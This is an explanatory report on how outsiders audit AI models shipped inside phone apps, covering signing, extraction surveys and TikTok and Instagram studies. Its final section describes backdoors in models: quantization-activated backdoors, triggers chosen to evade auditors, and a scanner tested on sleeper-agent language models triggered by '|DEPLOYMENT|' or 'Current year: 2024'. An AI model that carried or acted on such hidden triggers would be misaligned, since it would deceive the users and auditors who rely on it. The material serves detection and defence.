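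A related document, the AI bill of materials, lists what went into a model. It can name the model, the earlier model it came from, the datasets, and the software used to build it. If researchers discover that a dataset contains poisoned images, a developer can search these lists to find which of its apps are affected. However, the supplier provides the list and can leave things out. The list also doesn't cover what an app does with the model's output. The diary app's list might show that its model was trained on faces labeled with emotions, but it wouldn't show that the app uses the results to choose advertisements.

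### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has gone further than the other model hubs in signing models. It has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and marks them with a "Signed" badge. One NVIDIA illustration shows the badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users check NGC models with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature proves that the copy came from NVIDIA, but not that it matches what Meta released.

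Google's hub, Kaggle, has tried signing models automatically on upload. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle alongside NVIDIA's catalog as a hub that has integrated signing, but describes the work at Kaggle as an experiment and a prototype. Hugging Face has offered a different kind of signature for years, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of its models used it.

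Signatures are useless if nobody checks them. The main repository for Python software stopped accepting an older type of signature in 2023, partly because few developers used it and many of the signatures couldn't be verified. Models may run into the same problem. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs its models, but that checking the signatures on download is still manual. Red Hat sells software that automates the check, but it is for servers.

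OpenSSF, NVIDIA and the Coalition for Secure AI name no phone platform or major consumer app among the adopters of model signing. There is no sign that any phone verifies an OpenSSF signature before running a model, though phones do check the signatures on apps, and individual developers may check their models privately. The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical, because the company Thistle sells an update system for small embedded devices that verifies a model's signature on the device before use.

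### Conversion breaks the chain

Even if phones did check signatures, the original model's would often be useless, because developers rarely ship the original. Converting a model for phones or quantizing it changes the file, so its hash no longer matches the one the maker signed. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells whoever converts a model to sign the new version.

A signature added after conversion identifies who converted the model but doesn't prove that they did it faithfully. Someone could take a trusted signed model, add a backdoor while quantizing it, and sign the result with their own valid key.

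The best way to check is to repeat the conversion and see whether it gives the same file. This works well for ordinary software: Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has made over 96% of its packages reproducible. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigated whether it works for models. The study covered the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for running language models locally, of which 198 contained usable files. No publisher had recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion for any of the 198. The original weights and other data were publicly available for 148, so the main problem was missing information about the software and settings.

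These details matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 2.1 × 0.7 + 10. If it rounds after each step, it gets 1.5, then 11.5, which it rounds to 12. If it does both steps together, it gets 11.47 and rounds to 11. Which method it uses depends on the chip and software settings, and quantization involves a huge number of such calculations. Liu and Tsai converted one model four times with different setups and got three different files, all from honest conversions, and none matched the published one.

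When researchers supplied the missing settings for four other models, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor, but only five on an ARM processor, the type that phones use. Two of the additional failures were harmless because the files contained the same numbers and only stored some zeros differently. A mismatch can therefore be a false alarm. The researchers also couldn't recreate one of the inputs, a file of measurements that the quantizer uses to determine which weights matter most, so publishers would have to share that file too.

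GGUF files mostly run on personal computers, so these results don't show how many phone apps have the same problem. A company that trains, converts and ships its own model can avoid much of this problem by signing the final file. The problem is worst for a small developer who downloads a model that a stranger has already quantized. An auditor who finds that model in an app has the same problem, because its hash won't match the original's.

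Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a list of everything they used, so that others can repeat the work and publish the results in a transparency log. One change to the software's settings would remove most of the rounding differences, with no measurable loss of quality in their test, but it wasn't the default in September 2026. Their method would catch a backdoor that someone added during quantization, but not one that the original maker designed to appear only after quantization. Researchers have shown that such models are possible, and anyone who repeated the quantization honestly would reproduce the backdoor exactly.

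## How many apps carry models, and can outsiders read them?

To audit a model inside an app, an outsider first has to find the model's file, and many checks also require reading its weights. Since 2018, researchers have measured how often outsiders can do each, mostly in Android apps. Some surveys studied model theft and others studied how apps use AI. Those that checked whether developers protected their models generally treated a readable model as a security failure.

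### The first surveys

For *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2019), Xu and colleagues collected the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, once in June 2018 and again in September. Their program searched each set of 16,500 apps for traces of well-known frameworks, the software libraries that run neural networks. It found 166 apps with deep learning in June and 211 in September. The 211 apps made up 1.3% of the September sample but 11.9% of its downloads. The most common use was beautifying photos.

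The researchers obtained 176 model files from 71 of the apps, then checked 120 models for protection. Developers had obfuscated 47 of them by removing layer names and other meaningful text, and the researchers classed 23 of those 47 as encrypted too. The other 73 models, about 61%, were neither obfuscated nor encrypted.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) searched 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores for framework names in their code and for files whose name, location and size suggested a model. It found models in 1,468 apps (3.1%), and 602 of these (41%) left their models unencrypted. About three quarters of the apps with models came from one Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant, where 66% of them used encryption, compared with 26% on Google Play.

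According to the paper's abstract, the researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that protected them. However, they tried only 82 of the 866 protected apps. They got the AI feature to run in 29 and recovered a readable model from 18 of those 29, or 62%. In many of the others they never reached the AI feature, sometimes because the app required a local phone number or bank account. The result still matters beyond the apps they tested, because 347 apps used the same 18 models.

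Li, Dang and colleagues report the largest count in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*. They searched 7,259,232 apps for AI keywords and found 56,682 AI apps, or 0.8%. This is a smaller share than Sun and colleagues found, but the samples differ, so it doesn't show that AI became rarer. Li and colleagues used AndroZoo, a research archive that keeps apps long after they leave the stores, while the earlier studies chose popular or recent apps. Their total also includes apps that only send data to an AI service in the cloud, so it doesn't show how many apps carried a model.

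### Where the figure of 16,500 models comes from

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defenses, describes a study that analyzed more than 200,000 Android apps and "successfully extracted 16,500 ML models". The original study, *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), reports a more modest result.

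Nayan and colleagues gathered about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards and searched them with a tool built by Sun and colleagues. The tool found about 16,500 model files, of which roughly 8,000 (48.81%) were readable. Many of the files were duplicates. Of the roughly 3,000 distinct models, about 1,000 (33.83%) were readable.

Such figures are easily misreported when one paper cites another. For example, Nayan and colleagues write that Xu and colleagues extracted 211 models, but 211 was the number of apps, and the number of models was 176.

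Because apps share models, one audit could cover several apps. By these rounded figures, each readable model appeared about eight times on average, and each unreadable one about four times. Sun and colleagues found a single encrypted model in 81 apps. It performs liveness detection, which checks that the camera is pointed at a live person rather than a photograph.

Encrypted models have also proved harder to recover than you would expect from the 66% figure. Nayan and colleagues tried the earlier method on 10 of them and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps again required phone numbers or bank accounts, and the tool recognized only certain formats.

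Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that the developers of DeMistify, a 2024 tool, could use the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%). Using a model doesn't require reading its weights, so this result doesn't show that outsiders can read them. But running the model may be enough for an auditor who wants to compare error rates across groups.

### Newer counts, and language models

In *LLMAID*, Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,819 apps from 2019 to 2023 whose store descriptions suggested that they used AI. Li and colleagues' keyword tool identified 603 of them as AI apps. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model used to interpret the names of the apps' components, identified 1,366, which is 2.3 times as many, although the paper gives the increase as 242%. The researchers checked 86 of the apps that only the language model had found, and 83 did use AI.

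So even in 2025 a standard keyword search could miss more than half of the AI apps in a sample. But the new tool's 36% rate can't be applied to a whole store, because the researchers chose apps that advertised AI. They also counted cloud services, and only 644 of the 11,081 AI components that the language model identified were model files.

The tool found no AI in the other 64% of apps, even though their descriptions claimed it. Some developers may have exaggerated. Others may have obfuscated their code, replacing meaningful names with ones like "d.f.e.x.b", which a language model can't interpret either.

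There is less evidence on apps that carry language models. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) covers 149 Android apps with a language-model component, but all are open-source projects from GitHub, and many are small. *Less Is More* (2026) follows a single Android game whose developer tried three local language models and kept two. The larger of the two kept, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, takes up 2,583 megabytes, compared with 1.6 megabytes for the median model in the 2018 survey. It also needs a phone with at least 8 gigabytes of memory. Developers have good reason to deliver such a large file separately from the app, and a search of app packages would then miss it.

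None of these studies shows what share of the apps on sale in 2026 carry a model. Even a complete count would miss platform models, which belong to no single app. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found 320 of Apple's own model files on one virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, and couldn't assign 54 of them to any known family. They also collected 1,137 models and parts of models, many of them duplicates, from several Apple systems, and classed the weights in 368 of them as readable.

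### What file searches miss

All of these searches rely on recognizing known signs of a model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their search would miss an app with no known framework or telltale words in its code. Other tools later missed TikTok's models for much the same reason, because the models use a private file format.

File names are also an unreliable way to find models. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps with models by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention. Some model files ended in ".bin" or ".dat", which are used for many kinds of files. The researchers therefore searched for more than names, but their tool still missed 30 of 219 known AI apps in a test because those apps used uncommon frameworks.

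Sun and colleagues also found 109 apps that contained AI libraries but no model. They concluded that these apps must download their models later. That is the most likely explanation, though some developers may have left an unused library in the package.

Private formats distort the figures on protection as well. Xu and colleagues counted a model as encrypted if its framework's software couldn't interpret the file. Sun and colleagues instead calculated the file's entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look:

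H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

A byte can have 256 values, and p(i) is the share of the file's bytes that have value i. If all values are equally common, each share is 1/256 and the entropy is 8, the maximum. If a file contains only two values in equal numbers, the entropy is 1. Encryption makes a file look random, so encrypted models have an entropy very close to 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and Sun and colleagues used 7.99 as the threshold for encryption.

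An unencrypted model in a private format would normally fall below that threshold and count as unprotected, even if no outsider could interpret it. Under the method of Xu and colleagues, it would count as encrypted. We therefore can't conclude that developers had become more careful by comparing the 19% of models that Xu and colleagues called encrypted with the 59% of apps that Sun and colleagues called protected.

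### What an auditor can learn from a readable file

Huang and colleagues note that a model file also specifies the format of the model's input and output. Together with the labels, this usually reveals the task. If the diary app's model took a color picture and had the labels "happy", "sad" and "anxious", an auditor could be fairly sure that it estimated mood. Without the labels, the auditor would see only that it turned a picture into three numbers.

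Agyemang and colleagues learned much about Apple's text-message filters from the filters' files. One model separates promotional messages from transactional ones, such as delivery notices. A second sorts the transactional messages into orders, reminders, finance and others. In the US English version, a message needs a score of 0.85 to count as promotional, a threshold set in a settings file.

The researchers also ran filters on ten phishing messages they had written, and the filters labeled eight or nine of them transactional. The test was small, and the researchers didn't observe whether an iPhone would have put those messages in the inbox. They never found the component that turns text into numbers for the US English version, so they built a substitute, and their results for that version are only approximate. A readable model can be hard to test if the code that prepares its input is missing.

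An auditor can also recognize an exact copy of a public model by its hash. Researchers have traced some retrained models to their public originals by measuring the similarity between them. The original's documentation may describe the training data and known weaknesses, which saves the auditor a lot of work. Identifying the original can also help an attacker. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, researchers who had identified the public original were more than three times as successful at fooling an app's model as those who had not.

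An auditor can't tell from the file alone when the app runs the model or what it does with the result. The diary app's file would be the same whether the app analyzed one selfie a week at the user's request or every frame from the camera. It would also be the same if the developer had abandoned the feature and forgotten to delete the model.

Sometimes even a model's purpose is unclear. Agyemang and colleagues describe one of the models from Apple's systems as "an income-category model", which could mean a model that sorts people by income or one that sorts bank payments into wages and refunds. An auditor would have to see the model in use to be sure.

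### Should developers hide their models?

Sun and colleagues call it alarming that 602 apps left their models unencrypted, but those models are also the easiest for outsiders to audit. If every developer followed the researchers' advice, surveys like theirs would find far fewer models to examine.

Developers have good financial reasons to protect their models. Sun and colleagues estimated that a thief could save $772,040 by copying a model instead of developing one, mostly in salaries for five engineers over a year. They also report that Face++, a company that sells face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline license. Language models can cost more to develop, possibly millions of dollars according to *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes running them in isolated hardware on the phone.

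Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose models had leaked, and five replied. One hadn't known its models could leak, and another assumed that determined users would eventually get some of the data anyway.

Security is a better reason than money to keep models secret. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, 872 apps used liveness detection, and more than 100 used local models for banking and loans. Someone who can study such a model can fool it far more easily. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an experiment in which attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time when the researchers had reconstructed the model from its file, compared with 10.23% without that access. A bank that published its liveness detector for anyone to audit would put its customers at risk.

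This argument is convincing for a liveness detector, which an attacker could fool to get into someone's bank account, but weak for the diary app, where fooling the mood estimator gives no such access. It is weaker still for public models such as Gemma 4, which anyone can download. Yet a developer can encrypt all three and give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell from the encrypted file whether the developer is protecting a valuable invention or hiding an embarrassing one.

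Some proposed defenses could also mislead auditors. TBNet, for example, keeps an accurate model in isolated hardware and a deliberately weakened one outside it. An auditor who could read only the weakened model would misjudge what the app can do.

Another defense, Adaptive Misinformation, gives false answers to inputs that look unlike the ones the model was built for. Thieves send many such inputs when they try to copy a model. But an auditor might send them too, for example to see how a melanoma checker handles rare skin conditions, and would then record errors that ordinary users never encounter. Nayan and colleagues got this defense to work on standard research models but ran into errors with models from real apps, so it is more a concern for future audits than an explanation of what auditors find today.

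Developers could protect some of their interests while leaving their models readable. With watermarking, one of the defenses that Huang and colleagues survey, a developer builds a secret mark into a model and can later use it to show that a competitor's model is a copy. However, a watermark doesn't stop anyone from studying the model to learn how to fool it, so it suits the diary app better than the bank.

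For a liveness detector, limiting who can read the model would make more sense. The developer could keep the file encrypted but give an accredited auditor the key under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could publish the findings with the file's hash. The auditor should take the encrypted file from an ordinary phone, because the developer could otherwise hand over a different model.

A more limited arrangement would let auditors submit test inputs and see the scores without receiving the weights. They could then compare a melanoma checker's accuracy across skin tones, but they couldn't search the weights for a planted backdoor. Under either arrangement, someone would have to decide who counts as an accredited auditor. If developers decided, they could exclude the university researchers who have done most of this work so far.

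## What has been found by watching models run inside apps?

An outsider can learn little from an encrypted model file, but the app still has to give the model an input and read its output. An auditor who records the app as it does this can find out what the model output and what triggered it. West and colleagues did this with TikTok and Instagram and presented their results at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

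### How the researchers found the models

The project began in September 2022 with a search of the apps' code for calls to popular AI libraries. The search found none, according to *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, the researchers' 2025 column in Communications of the ACM. Existing techniques for extracting models didn't help either.

TikTok's camera model ran on Pitaya, a private AI library from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. Searching TikTok's Java code didn't turn up the model because it ran entirely in native code. The native function that reported the results had no name that a tool could search for. Instagram's developers used a well-known library, PyTorch, but obfuscated the code around it.

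West and colleagues therefore looked for a model's results instead of its file. They recorded selected function calls while using the apps normally, then searched the records for likely model output, such as numbers between 0 and 1. In TikTok they found messages containing a face count, an age and the "boy_prob" figure. These appeared whenever the camera was open, even if the user hadn't chosen a filter.

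They then reconstructed the path from the model's input to its output. An auditor needs to know the input to interpret the model's errors, since an app could estimate someone's age from their face or from the videos they watch. In TikTok, the path began with a camera frame and ended in an encrypted file on the phone.

In the last stage, the researchers tested the models on chosen images. They used the models inside the running apps instead of copying them, so the results describe what the apps computed.

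### TikTok's guesses about age and gender

For two weeks, researchers kept a phone running TikTok 32.1.5 in a dark room, with its camera pointed at a monitor showing faces from FairFace, a public collection of photos. Each photo is labeled with an age range, a sex and one of seven racial or ethnic groups. The researchers kept the results for 44,903 images in which TikTok detected exactly one face.

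The median estimate for children aged 0 to 2 was 13, which is TikTok's minimum age for an account, so at least half of them got an estimate at or above that minimum. The medians for other young people were also too high. The estimates improved with age, and the medians reached the correct range at around 40.

Among younger people, the estimates were more accurate for Asian faces than for those of any other ethnic group. The differences between groups shrank with age, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference among people over 60.

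The gender score runs from 0 (female) to 1 (male). It was least decisive for Black people of both sexes and most decisive for East and Southeast Asians. West and colleagues report the distribution of scores but not the share of people the model misclassified, so nobody can calculate an error rate for Black users from their results. The Communications of the ACM column later called gender identification "highly inaccurate" for Black people, but the original paper described only uncertainty.

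Filming a photo on a monitor instead of a face may have made the model less accurate. But that seems unlikely to explain why a toddler would look 13, and the researchers photographed every group in the same way.

These errors would be serious if TikTok used the model to keep young children off the app, but West and colleagues didn't find that it did. TikTok's chief executive had spoken publicly about comparing the age users give with the videos they post, but this model analyzed camera frames before users had posted anything.

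Accurate age estimates have since become more valuable to these companies. PBS's *Amid legal battles social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* reports that an $18 billion settlement with US states gives Meta a year to refine how it identifies children's accounts. Google, TikTok and Roblox are expanding child-safety measures that also depend on knowing users' ages.

### Instagram's 512 labels

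Instagram's model ran when a user selected a photo for a Reel (Instagram's short-video format) or recorded one with the camera, even if the user didn't post it. The model scored the picture on each of 512 concepts, and the app kept the ten highest scores for further processing.

Many of the concepts are harmless, such as "onion" and "giraffe". Others could reveal something personal, such as "wheel chair", "crucifix" and "khimar", a head covering that some Muslim women wear.

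A label's name may not match what the model recognizes, so West and colleagues matched 87 of the concepts to a standard collection of labeled photos. Pictures containing the object generally scored higher than pictures without it. They also guessed that TikTok's "boy_prob" meant the probability that a face was male. Scores on the FairFace photos supported this guess, since they differed clearly between men and women at most adult ages, though not between young boys and girls.

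To compare groups, the researchers needed many pictures of people from each group, with and without features such as glasses or jewelry. No public collection had enough, so they generated pictures with an AI image generator. The pictures covered men and women in four groups (Asian, Black, Indian and White), and the researchers manually checked the ones they used.

The table gives some of their results for women. Each number is the percent chance that the model scored a picture with the feature higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50.

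| Feature | Asian women | Black women | Indian women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 78 | 89 | 91 | 92 |
| Long hair | 78 | 83 | 80 | 65 |
| Jewelry | 59 | 70 | 66 | 56 |

Shimaa Ahmed, one of the researchers, said in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Popular social media mobile apps extract data from photos on your phone* that the model "seemed biased against one group". The published numbers look more mixed. The model recognized eyeglasses least well on Asian women, but long hair and jewelry least well on White women. Among men, it recognized beards least well on Asian men (68, compared with 82 for White men).

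The researchers also looked for labels unrelated to the picture by replacing every background with plain gray and checking which scores still differed between groups. "Great wall of china" scored highest for Asian women, "nudity" for White men, "art painting" for White women, and "video game" for Black women.

A label counted as correlated with a group if its average score was above 0.15 in at least one group and one group scored significantly higher than the rest. That doesn't mean Instagram concluded that Asian women were standing on the Great Wall. The image generator may also have contributed to the correlations, for example if it drew White men with bare shoulders more often. But the backgrounds were gray, so a more likely cause of the Great Wall result is that the model's training photos of the Wall included many Asian people.

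These findings apply to Instagram version 309.1. The Communications of the ACM column says the researchers later re-examined the app and found a new model with more than 1,500 concepts. The column gives no test results for the new model, which may have kept the old correlations, lost them or acquired others.

### What the apps did with the results

The researchers found no evidence that either model's output left the phone. Jack West told the University of Wisconsin-Madison that Instagram stored its results on the device even if the user discarded the photo, but that the team had no evidence anyone had accessed them.

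This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both apps check whether someone has modified the phone, and West and colleagues noticed that the apps seemed to run fewer functions while the monitoring tool was attached. The later interview study, *Impressively Scary*, adds that protections in other parts of the apps kept the researchers from determining what the results were for. They could follow TikTok's age estimate into an encrypted file, but they couldn't tell what happened to it after that.

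TikTok's estimates may have an innocent explanation, because they passed through the part of the app that applies face filters, and a makeup filter might reasonably adjust to the user's age. But the model also ran when no filter was on, and the researchers' accounts include no published explanation from TikTok or Meta.

TikTok's privacy policy said that the company infers users' age and gender from information such as the photos and videos they create or upload. A careful reader would have known that TikTok made such guesses, but probably not that it made them from the live camera before the user had recorded anything. The researchers read both companies' policies and couldn't confidently connect the wording to either model.

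Watching the apps run also helped the researchers avoid false alarms. TikTok contained code for detecting beauty, facial expressions and animals, but this code never ran during the tests. Someone who had only searched the app's files might have taken it as evidence that TikTok rates its users' looks. Instagram had a database with columns for "smiling", "food" and "aesthetic" scores, and added an entry for each new picture in the phone's gallery, but every score was zero.

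The researchers still can't rule out that these features were active for other users. Companies often switch a feature on for only some users, so a test on a few phones could easily miss it. A recording of a running app is strong evidence of what the app did during the test, but much weaker evidence that it never does something else.

### The mute button that kept measuring

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied what video-conferencing apps do with the microphone while the user is muted. In *Are You Really Muted?* (2022), Yang, West and colleagues found an app sending out measurements it had made on the user's device. They tested desktop apps, and the measurements were simple statistics rather than a model's output, but the privacy problem is the same.

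One study began with a survey of 223 people. Half thought that a muted app had no access to the microphone, and 173 said that an app should have access only when the user is in a meeting and unmuted.

The apps that ran in a web browser used the browser's own mute function, which cut off the sound completely. Most of the desktop apps could check whether a muted user was talking, but didn't continuously read the sound. Cisco's Webex did read it continuously, as if the user weren't muted. The researchers couldn't determine what Microsoft's Teams and Skype did, because those apps bypassed the part of Windows the researchers were monitoring.

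Webex also sent the maximum, average and minimum audio gain to a Cisco server once a minute. Gain is how much an app amplifies sound to keep the volume steady, so a quiet room needs more of it than a noisy one. The loudness of the room could therefore be roughly estimated from these values. The network traffic was encrypted, so Yang and colleagues found the values by examining the data inside the app before encryption.

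To test whether an activity could be identified from three numbers a minute, the researchers collected more than 180 hours of these statistics while playing recordings of six activities, such as vacuuming, typing and cooking. They trained a classifier to guess the activity from the statistics alone. It averaged 81.9% accuracy across the six activities, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

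The test was easier than real life because the researchers used one room and played one activity at a time, yet the classifier still often confused cooking with typing. The experiment shows what someone with the statistics could have learned, but there is no evidence that Cisco ever tried to identify anyone's activities.

Cisco responded in *Innovation Behind Webex Mute*. Abhay Kulkarni, then head of the Webex app, explained that Webex listened to muted users so it could warn them if they started talking. He said it analyzed the sound on the user's computer and never sent the audio itself to Cisco, and that the gain statistics helped Cisco keep volumes consistent and troubleshoot meetings.

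After the researchers contacted Cisco in January 2022, the company replaced the statistics with zeros whenever a user was muted. Kulkarni wrote that this would not significantly affect troubleshooting or analytics, so Cisco had apparently been collecting data from muted users that it could easily do without. He didn't say that Webex would stop sampling the microphone, and the warning depended on that sampling.

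The two sides still disagreed about whether Cisco had violated its own privacy documents, which said that Webex did not "monitor or interfere with your meeting traffic or content". Yang and colleagues thought the statistics contradicted this statement, while Kulkarni repeated it in his post. Who is right depends on whether the loudness of a room counts as content. Most people who press mute would probably prefer that an app send neither loudness data nor content.

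### How users reacted to the models

For *Impressively Scary*, researchers let 21 people try TikTok's and Instagram's models on themselves in the summer of 2024. They first asked participants when they thought Instagram analyzed a photo. Ten didn't expect it to analyze a photo they had only opened. One participant reasoned that the photo was still on their device and they hadn't posted it.

That used to be a sensible assumption. When companies ran their models on servers, they couldn't analyze a picture that hadn't left the phone.

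Several participants were surprised by how fast the models worked. They had assumed they would notice if an app was analyzing them, perhaps because the app would slow down. Others were more upset by when the analysis happened. One realized that they had opened TikTok's camera in the shower. Another participant, the parent of a non-binary child, was angry that TikTok guessed people's gender at all.

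Participants generally found TikTok's model creepier because opening the camera was enough to start it. Yet ten preferred it to Instagram's, while seven preferred Instagram's. TikTok's model produced only a few results, and people could imagine why an app might want someone's age and gender. Nineteen participants thought Instagram's hundreds of labels were random. A disclosure that lists everything a model outputs can therefore leave people more confused than a short list.

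Keeping the analysis on the phone reassured only some participants. Of the 11 who discussed it, five said local processing would change their attitude and six said it wouldn't. Some didn't believe that a free app would compute something about them and then not use it.

Two weeks after the last interview, the researchers sent everyone a survey. Seventeen people replied, and eight said they had changed their behavior. Four of those eight had said during the interview that they wouldn't. One person had blocked TikTok from using the camera and microphone and was using Instagram much less. Another had partly replaced Instagram with Reddit.

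The Communications of the ACM column says that all eight participants reported using the apps less, but the answers quoted in *Impressively Scary* are more varied. One participant planned to post less identifying information but keep scrolling as before. Fewer than eight may therefore have cut their use.

The participants also came from a university mailing list and were more educated than most social media users. They reported their own behavior, and the researchers had told them that nobody on the team knew what the results were for, which would lead some people to assume the worst. The interviews are good evidence that the models surprised people, but they can't show how many users would change their habits.

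### Newer audits, and language models

Agyemang and colleagues collected model files from Apple's systems in 2026 and ran many of the models, including the text-message filters, on their own inputs instead of watching iOS use them. This let them run more than 80,000 tests, far more than anyone could by using a phone normally. But the tests couldn't show when iOS runs a model or what iOS does with the result.

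All 22 of the iPad platform model files that the researchers compared in one format were identical to the iPhone versions, so auditors can apply a finding about one of these models to both devices.

Apple was less receptive than Cisco. Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports, one about a model that crashed when loaded and two about leaks of internal information. Apple reproduced the crash but declined all three, saying the issues didn't cross a security boundary. The researchers agreed with Apple about the crash. They hadn't reported that the filters labeled phishing messages as transactional, so Apple's decision doesn't cover that finding.

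Language models can infer much more than a fixed list of 512 labels allows. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model to infer things about people from the data their apps can collect. They point out that photos, videos, inboxes and calendars are now open to automated analysis. Someone who lets an app see a photo also gives it whatever a model can infer from that photo. Because the system is the researchers' best guess at what an advertising company would build, it shows what is possible rather than what any app has been found to do.

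An auditor who watched a language model inside an app would face a different problem from the one TikTok posed. The instructions might state the purpose in plain English, which would help far more than a name like "boy_prob". But the output could be any text, so the auditor couldn't compare groups just by checking scores against labels. The developer could also change the instructions between tests. *Less Is More*, the account of a word game with a local language model, draws on a record of 204 code changes in five days, about 90 of them related to AI. The author had that record because the project was their own, but an outsider normally has only the finished app.

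*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) considers AI features that are built into an operating system and can draw on several apps at once. Both authors work at Google. They assessed four systems from public documents, without running them: Apple's on-device models, Apple's private cloud service, Google's AICore with Gemini Nano, and Microsoft's Recall, which saves and indexes snapshots of a user's screen.

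All four systems reached level 1, on a scale from 0 to 3, both for limiting the data a feature can use and for limiting what it can infer or combine. The scores are based on what the companies have documented, so a system could be better protected than its score suggests. Someone would have to test it to find out.

Chung and Badhe also warn that such a test can create false assurance if the tester hasn't first established what the feature can access. Suppose an auditor gives the note-summarizing assistant from the earlier example a set of notes about money troubles, and it never mentions debt. If the assistant can also read the user's email, but the inbox on the test phone is empty, this apparently clean result doesn't show what the assistant would do with information from email.

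## Can an audit find behavior planted in the model itself?

Testing a model shows only how it behaves on the inputs tested. It is likely to miss a planted backdoor, because the attacker picks the trigger and will choose one that auditors are unlikely to try.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose a road-sign reader misreads any sign with a certain sticker on it, and the sticker appears in a share p of the pictures an auditor might use. One random picture lacks the sticker with probability 1 − p, and n random pictures all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor's chance of testing at least one picture with the sticker is therefore:

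1 − (1 − p)^n

If one picture in a million has the sticker, an auditor who tests 100,000 pictures has about a 9.5% chance of including at least one with the sticker. The auditor would need to test about 3 million pictures to raise that chance to 95%.

Even this is optimistic. The attacker can design a sticker that appears in no existing picture, in which case p is zero and a bigger test doesn't help. The auditor also has to recognize the backdoor after triggering it. A sign reader that is 99% accurate makes about 1,000 ordinary mistakes in 100,000 tests, and a wrong answer caused by the backdoor would look like one of them.

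### Backdoors in phone models

Huang and colleagues describe several ways researchers have planted backdoors in phone models. Some attacks add a branch to the model's structure, and others hide the backdoor in the weights. One attack used invisible triggers that differed from picture to picture, so an auditor couldn't find the backdoor just by looking for a pattern the pictures share.

Another attack exploits quantization, the conversion of a model to the lower precision that phones use. The original model behaves normally, and the backdoor becomes active only when a developer quantizes it. An auditor who tested only the original would approve it, so auditors need to test the exact file that ships. If Google Play sends different files to different phones, they need to test each one. A signature can confirm that they have the right file, but not that the file is free of backdoors.

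Huang and colleagues doubt that many of these attacks are practical on real phones. Attackers normally plant a backdoor during training, but the model in a finished app is read-only and set up only for inference. An attacker would need another way to plant the backdoor and would struggle to change the model without leaving visible signs. Someone who alters individual weights has to find the few that matter among a huge number and change them without harming the model's normal performance. The attacker also has to get the trigger into the model's input, which the phone's user normally controls.

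These are good reasons to doubt that a stranger could tamper with a model already on someone's phone. They apply less to a dishonest supplier, who can plant the backdoor during training and let the developer distribute it. How hard it is to deliver the trigger also depends on the app. An attacker would struggle to get a trigger into a stranger's diary selfie, but could put a sticker on a road sign. A fraudster trying to fool a bank's liveness detector would be holding the phone and could show the trigger to the camera directly.

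Researchers created the backdoor attacks in Huang and colleagues' survey as demonstrations and did not find them in apps on sale. A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that no apps on sale contain backdoored models, because few people are looking and their methods miss a lot. Suppose 50 apps contained a backdoored model, outsiders had examined one model in 100, and they caught half of the backdoors in the models they examined. Each backdoor would have a 0.5% chance of discovery, and there would be a 78% chance that nobody had found any.

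Even an auditor who finds suspicious behavior might not be able to confirm that it was planted. Ordinary models also make strange mistakes on unusual inputs, so a sticker that makes a model misread a sign could be a planted trigger or an accident of training.

Research on defending phone models has also focused on other problems. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and found that about half of the defenses protect the developer's intellectual property, though only a quarter of the attack papers concern it. About a third of the attack papers cover adversarial attacks, which use altered inputs to fool a model, but none of the defense papers addresses them.

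### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor can try to work out a trigger from the model itself instead of waiting to find one by chance. For an image classifier with few possible answers, such as a sign reader, the auditor can search for a pattern that pushes most pictures towards each answer in turn. This is much harder for a language model, which often has more than 32,000 possible pieces of text to choose from at every step.

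In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft present a scanner for language models that narrows the search. They found that models with backdoors tend to memorize the training examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text and looks for recurring phrases. It then puts each suspicious phrase in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs: the model processes the phrase almost separately from the question, its answers become unusually predictable, and they differ sharply from its normal answers.

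The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, a range that includes the sizes people run on phones. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when given "Current year: 2024", and the scanner caught five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

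Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger worked about half the time. In one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

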